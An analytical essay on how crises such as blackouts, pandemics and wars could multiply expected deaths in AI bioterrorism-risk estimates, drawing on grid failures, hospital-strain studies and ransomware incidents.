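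The limit of a quarter may not always hold. Whether a disease can sustain an epidemic depends partly on how people live, so crowded wartime shelters might allow an epidemic that would have died out in ordinary conditions, which would raise the first guess too. A pandemic could also lower the product. Ackerman and his colleagues expect masks, stay-at-home orders and faster vaccine development to help against a contagious attack, and an outbreak that begins while people are already avoiding one another has fewer chances to spread.

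Deaths per epidemic could rise much more. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million, within a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and a shortage of nurses, oxygen or vaccines could raise the toll substantially within that range. Estimating how far would require evidence on how hospitals and disease control perform under strain. The crisis would also have to be long, because epidemics in the data Righetti uses last one to three years. A ten-day blackout would barely change the final toll, but a long war or another pandemic could affect most of it.

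### Assuming a crisis and averaging over crises

Suppose that in a long crisis containment always fails, which multiplies expected deaths by 1.25, and that the average epidemic kills twice as many people. Both inputs are invented, although 1.25 is the largest increase from failed containment that Righetti's guesses allow. If the other parameters stay the same, expected deaths rise by a factor of 2.5, from 14,000 to 35,000 a year.

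That figure is a conditional risk, and it is a yearly rate. A crisis that lasted six months would account for about 17,500 expected deaths. To find the average over good and bad times, suppose also that such crises fill a tenth of the time and that attacks are equally likely throughout:

0.9 × 14,000 + 0.1 × 35,000 = 16,100.

| | Ordinary times | Average over all times | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
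| Expected deaths a year without new AI help | 2,000 | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with AI help | 14,000 | 16,100 | 35,000 |
| Difference due to AI | 12,000 | 13,800 | 30,000 |
| Largest uplift that adds no more than 12,000 deaths | 10 points | 8.7 points | 4 points |

An assessor who averages therefore raises the estimate by 15%, and one who assumes a crisis raises it by 150%. Their estimates can differ by a factor of more than two even if they agree on every fact, because they are answering different questions. The average suits a decision that will stand for many years and cannot change with conditions, such as releasing open weights. The estimate that assumes a crisis is the one to use for deciding what safeguards to have in place during one.

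The average is this close to the ordinary figure only because the example assumes that a crisis doesn't change the number of attempted attacks. If a crisis tripled the number of attempts, expected deaths during it would be 105,000 a year and the average would be 23,100. If it cut attempts to a third, expected deaths during it would be about 11,700 a year, below the ordinary rate, and the average would be slightly under 14,000. The average can therefore depend more on whether hazards occur independently or tend to cause each other than on how bad each one is.

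### From expected deaths to a threshold

The last row of the table starts with a tolerable risk and calculates the capability that would produce it, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The limit of 12,000 added deaths is used only to match Righetti's scenario. If deaths rise in proportion to uplift, each percentage point adds 1,200 deaths a year in ordinary times and 3,000 in the crisis, so the allowed uplift falls from 10 points to 4. A regulator would presumably choose a much lower limit, but the allowed uplift would still fall by the same proportion.

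A limit on total deaths is stricter. If the limit is 14,000, the crisis accounts for 5,000 deaths before AI adds any. The remaining 9,000 allow 3 points of uplift.

The assumption that deaths rise in proportion to uplift is a simplification. In Righetti's scenario, the AI model helps PhD biologists and people without degrees as well as science and engineering graduates, and it makes less-trained people twice as likely to try because success looks more achievable. When he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If people become more willing to try as they become more able, doubling the uplift could roughly quadruple the added deaths. The crisis would then reduce the allowed uplift by less, from 10 points to about 6.

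A stricter threshold is also harder to test. Righetti describes a trial with 100 participants. If they are split evenly between the two groups, a difference of ten percentage points is five people, and a difference of four points is two. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap of two people, so a developer that adopted the crisis threshold would need a much larger trial to tell whether a model exceeded it.

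The assumption of a crisis changes the verdict only for models fairly near the threshold for severe harm, which are also the ones that developers find hardest to judge. Righetti concludes that his scenario meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An extra 12,000 deaths a year exceeds that threshold even without a crisis. A model with a single point of uplift is closer to the threshold, at about 1,200 added deaths in ordinary times and 3,000 in the crisis.

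### Crises already in the data

Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on past pandemics, some of which happened during crises. One of his sources covers epidemics since 1600, and another reviews the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, the worst of which spread during the last year of the First World War. If wartime hunger and overcrowding contributed to those death tolls, doubling the average to allow for a crisis counts part of their effect twice.

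The objection is right about the size of the adjustment. Suppose one past epidemic in ten struck during a crisis and killed twice as many people as it otherwise would have. An overall average of 2.5 million deaths would then imply an average of about 2.3 million in ordinary times and 4.5 million in a crisis. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths would fall to about 12,700 for ordinary times. The crisis estimate, which includes failed containment, would fall from 35,000 to about 31,800. If half of past epidemics had struck during crises, the crisis estimate would be only about 23,300.

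Double counting is a bigger problem for the case for averaging. If historical data contain the right share of crises, an estimate based on them already includes most of the averaging, and repeating it adds little. In the example with one epidemic in ten, the corrected average is about 14,600, compared with 14,000 without any adjustment. The comparison between good and bad times still holds, because expected deaths in the crisis are still 2.5 times those in ordinary times. A single average is therefore too high for a quiet year and too low for a war, and a developer deciding what to do in either would want separate estimates.

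Doubling the deaths may be too much for the largest epidemics. One that killed 2.5 million people would fill hospitals in many countries even if they had been half empty when it began, and the historical death tolls include people who died because no hospital bed was available. If hospitals were full from the start, those shortages would begin some weeks or months earlier. Doubling seems more plausible for smaller outbreaks, which a health service with spare capacity might have handled.

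### A small factor in a wide range

Righetti's range for expected deaths in the AI scenario, from 1,200 to 305,000, spans a factor of about 250. A factor of 2.5 is small by comparison, so an assessor might reasonably ask why it is worth considering.

The estimate remains very uncertain. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that limits in biological data, differences between places and the hands-on nature of laboratory skill make AI uplift hard to measure and credible baselines hard to set. Some pairs of Righetti's reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap. The reviewers' ranges also widened as the questions moved further from the laboratory. The typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. A single choice about the historical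 data can change the estimate more than the crisis does. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts most of the estimates of average deaths that Righetti compares from between 1 and 4.5 million to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

Most of this uncertainty, however, is the same in ordinary times and in the crisis. Nobody knows how many people want to start an epidemic, but the same number appears in both estimates, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The factor of 2.5 depends only on how the crisis affects containment and deaths. The crisis raises the whole range, to between 3,000 and about 760,000.

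How much such a shift matters depends on where the limit is set. This example uses an invented limit of 100,000 expected deaths a year and assumes that the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies instead of adding. With Righetti's median and a range as wide as his, the chance that the true figure exceeds the limit is about 12% in ordinary times and 27% in the crisis. A regulator who wanted to keep that chance below 20% would accept the model in ordinary times and reject it in the crisis, even though the range is enormous in both cases.

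The objection applies more strongly to a developer that already plans for the worst. The top of Righetti's range for ordinary times is about 22 times his median, so a threshold based on the top of that range would cover a crisis like this one many times over. OpenAI's safety margin would not cover it, because the margin accounts only for uncertainty about a model's capabilities.

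## How failures compound: evidence from infrastructure and disasters

The average in the bioterrorism example stayed close to the ordinary figure because the example treated attacks as equally likely in good times and bad. But real failures often happen together. A storm can bring down power lines and flood a hospital on the same night, and a power failure can stop the water pumps a few hours later. Climate scientists, engineers and disaster researchers have studied such combinations but disagree about how often a second failure turns a manageable problem into a catastrophe.

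### Compound events, cascades and common causes

A compound event is two or more hazards or failures that together do more harm than any of them would alone. Climate researchers use the term a little more broadly. *A typology of compound climate and weather events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk, and sorts these combinations into four types.

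- In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes a hazard worse, as when heavy rain falls on deep snow and causes a flood.
- In a multivariate event, several hazards strike the same place together, as when a storm swells a river and pushes the sea up its mouth.
- In a temporally compounding event, hazards follow one another, as when one rainstorm after another fills a lake.
- In a spatially compounding event, hazards in several regions add up to one impact, as when El Niño brings drought to maize growers on several continents.

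An attack during a blackout fits the first type best, with the blackout as the precondition and the attack as the hazard.

The fourth type often involves a common cause, where one event produces several failures that don't cause one another. Zscheischler and colleagues' review, *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, cites research on a pattern of large atmospheric waves that can bring hot weather to parts of North America, Europe and Asia at once. Simultaneous heatwaves in all three regions were 22 times more likely in summer weeks with the pattern than in those without it. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three events, two of which fell in weeks with the pattern. The review describes efforts to quantify and predict such combinations as still in their infancy.

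A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next. The disaster researchers Gianluca Pescaroli and David Alexander define a cascading disaster more narrowly. In their 2015 definition, which Fraunhofer's *Cascading Disasters* reproduces, the later events are unexpected and tend to be "at least as serious as the original event". Japan's 2011 disaster clearly meets that definition. According to *What are Cascading Disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019), the earthquake killed about 100 people and the tsunami that followed killed at least 19,360. The nuclear accident at Fukushima followed the tsunami.

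Alexander and Pescaroli argue that the size of a disaster depends more on where a society's weak points overlap than on the event that triggers it. British hospitals, for example, must have generators and enough diesel for 11 days. But few of those generators are adequately tested or can run at full speed for long, and many are in poor repair. A hospital might therefore lose power on the first day even if it has the required diesel.

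Researchers have not settled on terms for complex risk. In *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) found at least a dozen in recent UN climate reports, most of them chosen by individual authors. They reserve "compound" for risks that interact and use "aggregate" for independent events that coincide, such as a wildfire and an earthquake. Alexander and Pescaroli would count a pure coincidence as compound. Anyone estimating the probability of such events has to consider whether they interact or merely coincide.

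Simpson and colleagues also treat people's responses as a source of risk. When Cape Town nearly ran out of water in 2018, wealthy households paid for private supplies, which threatened the city's water revenue just as it faced expensive decisions about new sources. The framework has three levels of complexity. The simplest assessment considers one hazard, one weakness, one kind of exposure and one response. The next allows several of each to interact, and the most complex considers several risks at once. Simpson and colleagues warn that assessing each risk separately can underestimate both the individual risks and the total. An AI risk assessment that assumes ordinary conditions would probably belong at the simplest level.

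Interactions can also reduce harm. During the 2018 heatwave, drought cut harvests in northern and central Europe by up to half in places, but the same weather pattern brought more rain than usual to southern Europe. Good harvests there prevented larger price rises.

### The arithmetic of dependence

The chance that two failures, A and B, both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B once A has happened:

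P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a regional power failure and a failure at the waterworks each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, meaning that a power failure doesn't change the waterworks' chance of failing, both happen in 0.01% of years (1% × 1%), or once in 10,000 years. If the waterworks has a 20% chance of failing whenever the power does, both happen in 0.2% of years (1% × 20%), or once in 500 years.

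The waterworks still fails in 1% of years overall. Dependence makes the two failures more likely to fall in the same year, but no more frequent, so the share of years with at least one failure falls from 1.99% to 1.8%. Whether this overlap matters depends on how much harm the two failures do together. In the table, each harms 100 people when it happens alone.

| People harmed when both fail | Expected harm a year if independent | Expected harm a year if dependent |
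|---|---|---|
| 100 (the same people suffer both) | 1.99 | 1.8 |
| 200 (the harms add up) | 2 | 2 |
| 5,000 (the harms multiply) | 2.48 | 11.6 |

An assessor can ignore dependence when calculating the average harm if the harms add up, but if they multiply, ignoring it understates the average by a factor of nearly five.

A common cause can produce the same probabilities as a cascade. Suppose severe storms come in one year out of 20, and in such a year the power and the waterworks each have a 20% chance of failing, whatever happens to the other. In calm years neither fails. Each then fails in 1% of years (5% × 20%) and both fail in 0.2% (5% × 20% × 20%), as before. But the remedies differ, because a generator at the waterworks would prevent the cascade but wouldn't help if a storm flooded the building.

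These figures count two failures in the same year as coinciding, which overstates how often independent failures overlap. If each failure lasts a week, two independent ones overlap only about once in 260,000 years. But when a power failure causes a waterworks to fail, the power is still off at the time, so the dependent pair still overlaps about once in 500 years.

The error grows with the number of defences. In the imagined attack on the town's water, staff might notice an odd reading, a laboratory might detect the contamination, or a public warning might arrive in time. Suppose each of these three defences fails 2% of the time in an ordinary week and 50% of the time in a long blackout, and blackouts take up one week in a thousand. An assessor who looks up the overall failure rates will find a little over 2% for each defence. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that about one attack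 in 116,000 would get past them all.

The correct probability that every defence fails is about one in 7,500. During a blackout it rises to one in eight, and blackouts account for 94% of such failures despite taking up a thousandth of the time. The assessor's three average failure rates were accurate, but multiplying them was a mistake because all three depend on whether there is a blackout.

Righetti's formula for bioterrorism avoids part of this problem because he estimates the chance of getting past practical obstacles only for people who already have the laboratory skill. But it has no term for a war or a pandemic that changes several steps at once.

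### What the N-1 rule protects against

Electricity grids are a useful test because their operators explicitly plan for failure. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after losing any one of its N elements, such as a line, transformer or generator.

A city might draw 900 megawatts through three identical lines that can each carry 500. This grid meets the rule that it must survive the loss of any one line, because the other two would carry 450 each. Once a line has failed, the grid no longer meets the rule, because if a second line failed, the third would have to carry all 900 megawatts, nearly twice its limit, and would disconnect to prevent damage. To meet the rule again, the operators have to reduce the flow to 500 megawatts, either by starting generators inside the city or by cutting off some customers.

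A grid's N-1 test result therefore applies only to the condition in which the grid was tested, and operators have to repeat the test when that condition changes. A frontier risk assessment that assumes working hospitals and power resembles a test done with all three lines in service. It can be correct under that assumption and still be a poor guide to what happens once one of those services has failed.

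On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and operators did not realise that their grid had changed. Over about 35 minutes, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators did not cut demand in time. Shortly after four o'clock, the overloads spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

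The rule offers little protection when one cause disables many elements. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas increased demand for heating and froze equipment at power stations and gas wells. The grid operator ordered power cuts to prevent a total collapse, but some cuts hit facilities that supplied gas to the power stations, which made the shortage worse. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many for days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them caused by the cold. That count covers the whole storm, so it doesn't show how many people would have survived the same weather with the heating on.

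### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened without a storm. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, blamed a series of cumulative circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The trade publication Power Peak Digest reported that planning checks had found no violation of that criterion beforehand.

Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in describing the event as beyond what its rules required. But a 49-member panel, led by experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, also found no single cause. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse to several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

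Many wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations gave less support than expected under the rules. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only a little further before generators would disconnect to prevent damage.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows on the grid began to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that calmed the oscillations but also reduced the load on some lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltage. Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so staff had switched off some of the devices that hold it down. By 12:32, about 58% of those devices' capacity was in use. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and did not have time. Simpson and colleagues' point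 about responses applies here, since a correct response to one problem contributed to the next.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers, the standard defence against a power shortage, but they could not stop a collapse that began with excess voltage. This was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, so records of past blackouts would have done little to help an assessor estimate its probability.

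The 2025 Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours. Officials reported eight deaths, half of them from causes such as fires and carbon monoxide from generators. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares deaths from all causes with the number expected without a blackout. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain (95% range 28 to 300) over the day of the blackout and the next two days, an increase of 2.4%. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the extra deaths. The paper found no clear increase in Portugal.

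García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a similar estimate of 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, but their range included zero. Both papers count deaths in the same country over the same days, so their agreement is only modest support for the estimates. Over a full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate falls to 72 extra deaths, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. This may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because ordinary variation over the longer period hides a real increase.

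Deaths rose more during other blackouts. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked the 2003 blackout to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths and a 122% rise in accidental ones. They also cite research that linked a 2019 blackout in Tokyo, after a typhoon, to an 11% rise in all deaths over three days. An 11% rise in Spain would have meant about 770 extra deaths instead of 167. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that the mild spring weather may explain some of the difference, but the blackouts also differed in length, and the researchers used different methods. These cases are consistent with bad weather making blackouts deadlier, but they don't show by how much.

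### Why many failures stay contained

Alexander and Pescaroli expect most future disasters to be cascading events to some degree, because modern societies depend heavily on networks. Evidence from everyday failures is more reassuring. In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (2011), van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues used news reports of infrastructure incidents and found that cascades were fairly common but most stopped quickly. Nearly all the cascades followed a few known routes out of the energy and telecommunications networks, and few ran in both directions. They conclude that this weakens the case for more intrusive government oversight.

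Journalists probably miss many small failures that never spread, so the true share of contained failures may be even higher than in the reports. But ordinary incidents are a poor guide to the rare ones that cause most of the harm. If 99 cascades out of 100 harm ten people each and the other harms 100,000, a researcher who observes only the 99 will put the average at ten people, when it is about 1,010.

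Even the Iberian collapse did not disturb the rest of Europe's grid, apart from a small area of France near the border that lost power very briefly. The lines to France disconnected, which left Spain and Portugal without help but kept the failure from spreading.

People also limit the damage from disasters. Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, spent decades studying how people behave after earthquakes, floods and explosions. They found that panic is rare, that neighbours carry out many of the first rescues, and that widespread looting is unusual. Films and news reports often suggest the opposite, but it would be a mistake for an assessor to assume that a society in crisis is lawless.

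One exception was the New York blackout of July 1977, when looters and arsonists damaged more than a thousand shops and police arrested over 3,000 people. When the city lost power again in 2003, it stayed largely calm. In 1977 New York was in a financial crisis and had high unemployment, which may help explain the difference, though two blackouts are too few to establish this. Much of the sociological research also covers sudden disasters in countries with working governments, so it is weaker evidence about long wars.

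Cooperation would reduce the harm in the water example but not change its conclusion. If neighbours going door to door halved the number of people harmed by a successful attack during the blackout, from 500 to 250, the model's contribution would fall from 30 people per attempt to 15, which is still 50 times the figure in ordinary conditions.

Spare capacity often decides whether a second failure makes things much worse. If a district has 100 idle water tankers, two emergencies that need 40 each cause no shortage, even together. Two that need 60 each are harmless separately but leave the district 20 short if they coincide. If a blackout has already taken all 100 tankers, an attack that needs 60 leaves the district 60 short, and one that needs 120 leaves it 120 short. Once no spare capacity is left, further emergencies no longer multiply the harm, but every additional need goes unmet.

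To estimate how a crisis would change the harm from an attack, an assessor therefore has to ask how much capacity the crisis has used up, as well as how severe it is. Duration matters because a longer crisis uses up more capacity. A ten-day blackout would nearly empty an 11-day stock of diesel, while a ten-hour blackout would use little of it. The deaths measured in Spain are therefore weak evidence about deaths on the tenth day of the imagined blackout, when batteries, fuel and medicines would be running out together.

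Keeping systems separate can matter as much as their capacity. One attack can cut off water to two towns that share a control centre, whereas an attacker would have to succeed twice if the towns had separate systems. The drawback is that a town that has cut its connections cannot get power or water from its neighbour.

### What papers on AI risk say about compound failure

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models, infrastructure or decision processes, their failures may become correlated. This is the common-cause problem, with a shared model as the cause instead of the storm. They insist that each step from an initial failure to a global catastrophe needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

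Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates risks that follow a direct path to harm from those that involve feedback and cascades. Chin notes that the EU's Code of Practice lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that can inform which systemic risks developers consider, but classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as direct risks, in which someone misuses a model, releases a weapon and people die. This describes the attacker's route well enough but leaves less room for the state of the health service, which could change the number of deaths even if the attacker did the same things. The paper draws its pathways as flowcharts and does not assign probabilities to them.

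The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula from national security, in which risk equals threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three at once. A crisis could also raise all three, and if it doubled each, the risk would be eight times as high. But the formula works only if all three values describe the same state of the world. An assessor who combined a wartime value for threat with peacetime values for vulnerability and consequence would repeat the mistake in the example of the three defences.

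None of these three works estimates how much more likely an attack or a defence failure becomes once a crisis has begun. The dependence formula requires that number, and the 20% used above was invented.

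## What pandemics and wars do to attackers, defenders and victims

COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine show how a crisis can change attackers, defenders and victims, though they do not provide the missing number. These changes can raise or lower risk. During the pandemic, patients in crowded hospitals were more likely to die, yet influenza almost disappeared. The war brought Ukraine more dangerous attackers but also made it better at defending itself.

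### Deaths in crowded hospitals

Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, studied 144,116 adults who entered hospital with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, they calculated a surge index, which compares the number of COVID-19 patients with the usual number of beds and gives extra weight to the sickest, so that a patient on a ventilator counts as five on an ordinary ward.

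After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying rose with the index. Compared with the quieter half of hospital-months, they were 11% higher between the 50th and 75th percentiles, 42% higher between the 90th and 95th, and twice as high in the most crowded 1%. If 15% of patients die in a quiet hospital, doubling the odds from 15:85 to 30:85 raises the death rate to 26%, which is a little less than double.

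Kadri and colleagues attribute 5,868 of the 25,344 deaths to strain, with a 95% range from 3,584 to 8,171. On that estimate, strain multiplied deaths by 1.3. A later study looked at 620 US hospitals during the Delta wave in the second half of 2021, when doctors had better treatments. It linked about one COVID-19 death in five to strain, according to CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths*. That share implies a factor of 1.25.

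These factors are well below the hypothetical doubling of deaths in the bioterrorism example. With 1.3 in place of 2, expected deaths during the crisis would be about 23,000 a year instead of 35,000. But the US figures cover only people who got into hospitals that had electricity, running water and most of their staff, and a war could leave many victims with no hospital at all.

The figures could also be too high, because hospitals fill up when a disease is at its worst, and patients may then be sicker in ways that records miss. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* followed more than 7,000 patients from August 2020 to May 2021. Their risk of death rose during the winter surge and returned to its earlier level in spring, as would be expected if crowding increased deaths, but patients also seemed more severely ill when they arrived during the surge.

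The victims of an attack might not have the disease that is filling the wards. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* (McAlister, Chu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same surge index in two Canadian provinces to patients with five other common conditions, including stroke and heart failure. As COVID-19 cases filled the hospitals, deaths rose among COVID-19 patients but not among the others. McAlister and colleagues read this as a sign of resilience, but it may partly reflect who got a bed, since the patients without COVID-19 admitted during surges were younger and had fewer other illnesses. The study could not count people who died at home without being admitted.

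*Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* covers US surgical patients during the first wave, from March to May 2020. The odds of death after surgery rose 38% more in hospitals with very high numbers of COVID-19 patients than in hospitals with few. The difference was 40% for emergency surgery, with no clear difference for planned operations. According to McAlister and colleagues, 18 of 30 observational studies from before the pandemic found more deaths when hospitals were short of capacity. An assessor could therefore defend a factor of about 1.3 for victims who resemble COVID-19 patients, but has much less evidence for victims of poisoning or burns.

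### Ransomware during the pandemic

COVID-19 barely changed terrorists' interest in biological weapons, as far as RAND and others could tell. But extortionists profit from a victim's desperation. Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them, and a hospital full of patients has little time to bargain. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites documents showing that large ransomware groups such as Trickbot deliberately targeted health care during the pandemic. It adds that staff stress and hurriedly adopted, insecure systems for remote appointments seem to have given attackers more openings.

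Ransomware attacks on US health-care providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, but it is unclear how much of the increase was due to COVID-19. The rise began before the pandemic, and gangs were also collecting more from other industries. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) cites a US agency that identified $590 million in suspected ransomware transactions in the first half of 2021, compared with $416 million in the whole of 2020.

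McGlave and colleagues studied what happened to patients. They identified 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. They focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack was discovered, because a hospital under attack may send some of its sickest new arrivals elsewhere. They compared these patients with people who had left the same hospitals in the previous five weeks, then checked how much larger the difference was than at hospitals that weren't attacked.

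The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, relative to other hospitals in the same state, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Relative to hospitals attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, the increase was between 36% and 55%. The abstract of the paper's final 2026 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), puts the overall increase at 34–38%.

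However, McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home, so the attacks may have changed when and where patients died more than how many died.

The study also cannot show whether a pandemic makes such an attack deadlier. Most of the attacks took place in 2020 and 2021, so the average already largely reflects pandemic conditions, and adding a factor for hospital strain would risk counting that strain twice.

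Spare capacity at nearby hospitals seems to have limited the harm. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients at targeted hospitals fell by 17–25%, and neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients who went elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at the neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) mentions an attack on four facilities that increased emergency visits at nearby ones by 15%. Hospitals can absorb that increase in an ordinary week, but in the worst weeks of a pandemic they might have to turn the extra patients away.

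The ransomware attack of May 2021 hit Ireland's entire public health service, so hospitals had few unaffected neighbours to turn to. On 18 March, a worker at the Health Service Executive (HSE) had opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The attackers moved through the network for eight weeks, and the HSE did not open an investigation despite several warnings. At one in the morning on 14 May, the attackers set off the ransomware. The HSE switched off all its computer systems in response, which left staff at about 4,000 sites without patient records, laboratory systems or email. According to The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

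Ireland refused to pay, but the attackers released the decryption key after six days. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half its applications a month after the attack, and it did not recover all its servers until 21 September. PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key. The attacked US hospitals, by comparison, were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks, though some of their computers may have taken longer to repair.

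PwC notes that HSE managers drew on their experience of handling COVID-19. The vaccination system ran in the cloud, and the attackers did not encrypt it. The timing was also fortunate, because Ireland's worst wave of COVID-19 had peaked in January. Although the attack occurred during a pandemic, it therefore did not test what happens when a country loses its medical records while its intensive-care units are full.

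### The missing influenza season

A pandemic can also make a biological attack less likely to spread. In the northern winter of 2020–21, US clinical laboratories found influenza in 0.2% of more than a million samples. *Changes in Influenza and Other Respiratory Virus Activity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Olsen, Winn and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.8 hospital admissions for influenza per 100,000 people that winter, about 99% fewer than the 62 to 103 in each of the four previous seasons.

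The southern hemisphere had already missed its own flu season. Between April and July 2020, laboratories in Australia, Chile and South Africa found only 51 cases in 83,307 tests (0.06%), compared with 13.7% in the same months of the three previous years. Olsen, Azziz-Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), in *Decreased Influenza Activity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, caution that such comparisons cannot prove that masks, distancing and school closures were responsible. The collapse in international travel may also have contributed, as may the spread of COVID-19 itself, since one virus can sometimes suppress another. A lack of testing does not explain the fall, because *COVID-19 and Seasonal Influenza* shows that the worldwide share of positive tests dropped from 16.6% to 0.11% while the number of tests almost doubled.

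COVID-19 kept spreading under the same restrictions because it is more contagious than influenza. According to the 2020 paper, a person with seasonal influenza infects 1.28 others on average when nobody is immune or takes precautions, and a person with COVID-19 infects between 2 and 3.5. An epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Influenza dies out if precautions prevent 22% of infections (1 − 1/1.28), whereas COVID-19 requires between 50% and 71%. Precautions that prevented 40% of infections would end an influenza epidemic but only slow the spread of COVID-19.

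This would lower Righetti's 80% guess for the chance that a deliberate outbreak takes hold, perhaps by a lot for a mildly contagious disease and hardly at all for a very contagious one. The benefit lasts only as long as the precautions. Olsen and colleagues warned in 2021 that people who had avoided influenza for a year would have less immunity to it, which could make the next epidemic worse. Not every virus stayed suppressed, either. Rhinoviruses, which cause many colds, were back near their usual seasonal levels before the end of 2020.

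Some of the improvements outlast the pandemic. Scientists developed, tested and began distributing COVID-19 vaccines within a year of identifying the virus. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* reports that the number of African Union members able to sequence genomes, which helps laboratories identify and track a virus, grew from 7 in 2020 to 46 in 2026. *The Case for Genomic Surveillance in Africa* puts the number at 53 of 55 in 2024, so the two must be counting different things, but the increase is very large by either count.

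The stage of a pandemic may matter as much as its severity. In the first months, hospitals fill up and laboratories cannot keep pace. Two years later, a country may have more laboratories and vaccine factories than it started with, but its people may be tired and less willing to stay at home.

### Cyberattacks that escaped the war

War changes the motives of states more directly than a pandemic does. Fear of retaliation discourages a government at peace from wrecking another country's power grid, but this restraint is much weaker once the two countries are fighting. In December 2015, during the war in eastern Ukraine, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours.

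Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware but gave victims no working way to recover their files. It arrived in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file their taxes. It then copied itself from computer to computer, so any multinational with an office in Ukraine could carry it abroad. NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Merck had to borrow doses of one of its own vaccines from a US government stockpile. Two hospitals in Pennsylvania went about a week without the computers they used for cardiology, radiology and surgery. The malware even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

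PwC mentions NotPetya in its review of the Irish attack because the Irish ransomware, unlike NotPetya, could not spread by itself. If it had been able to, it might have reached medical devices.

Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but only because it found one intact copy of the data that controlled access to its network. That copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the machine holding it before the malware arrived. The power cut helped Maersk recover, which an assessor who assumed that failures always make each other worse would not have predicted.

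The next attack to cross borders came about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Hackers erased the software on tens of thousands of modems connected to a satellite network owned by the US company Viasat. The network served the Ukrainian armed forces, but also households in France and the operators of about 5,800 German wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity, but engineers could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

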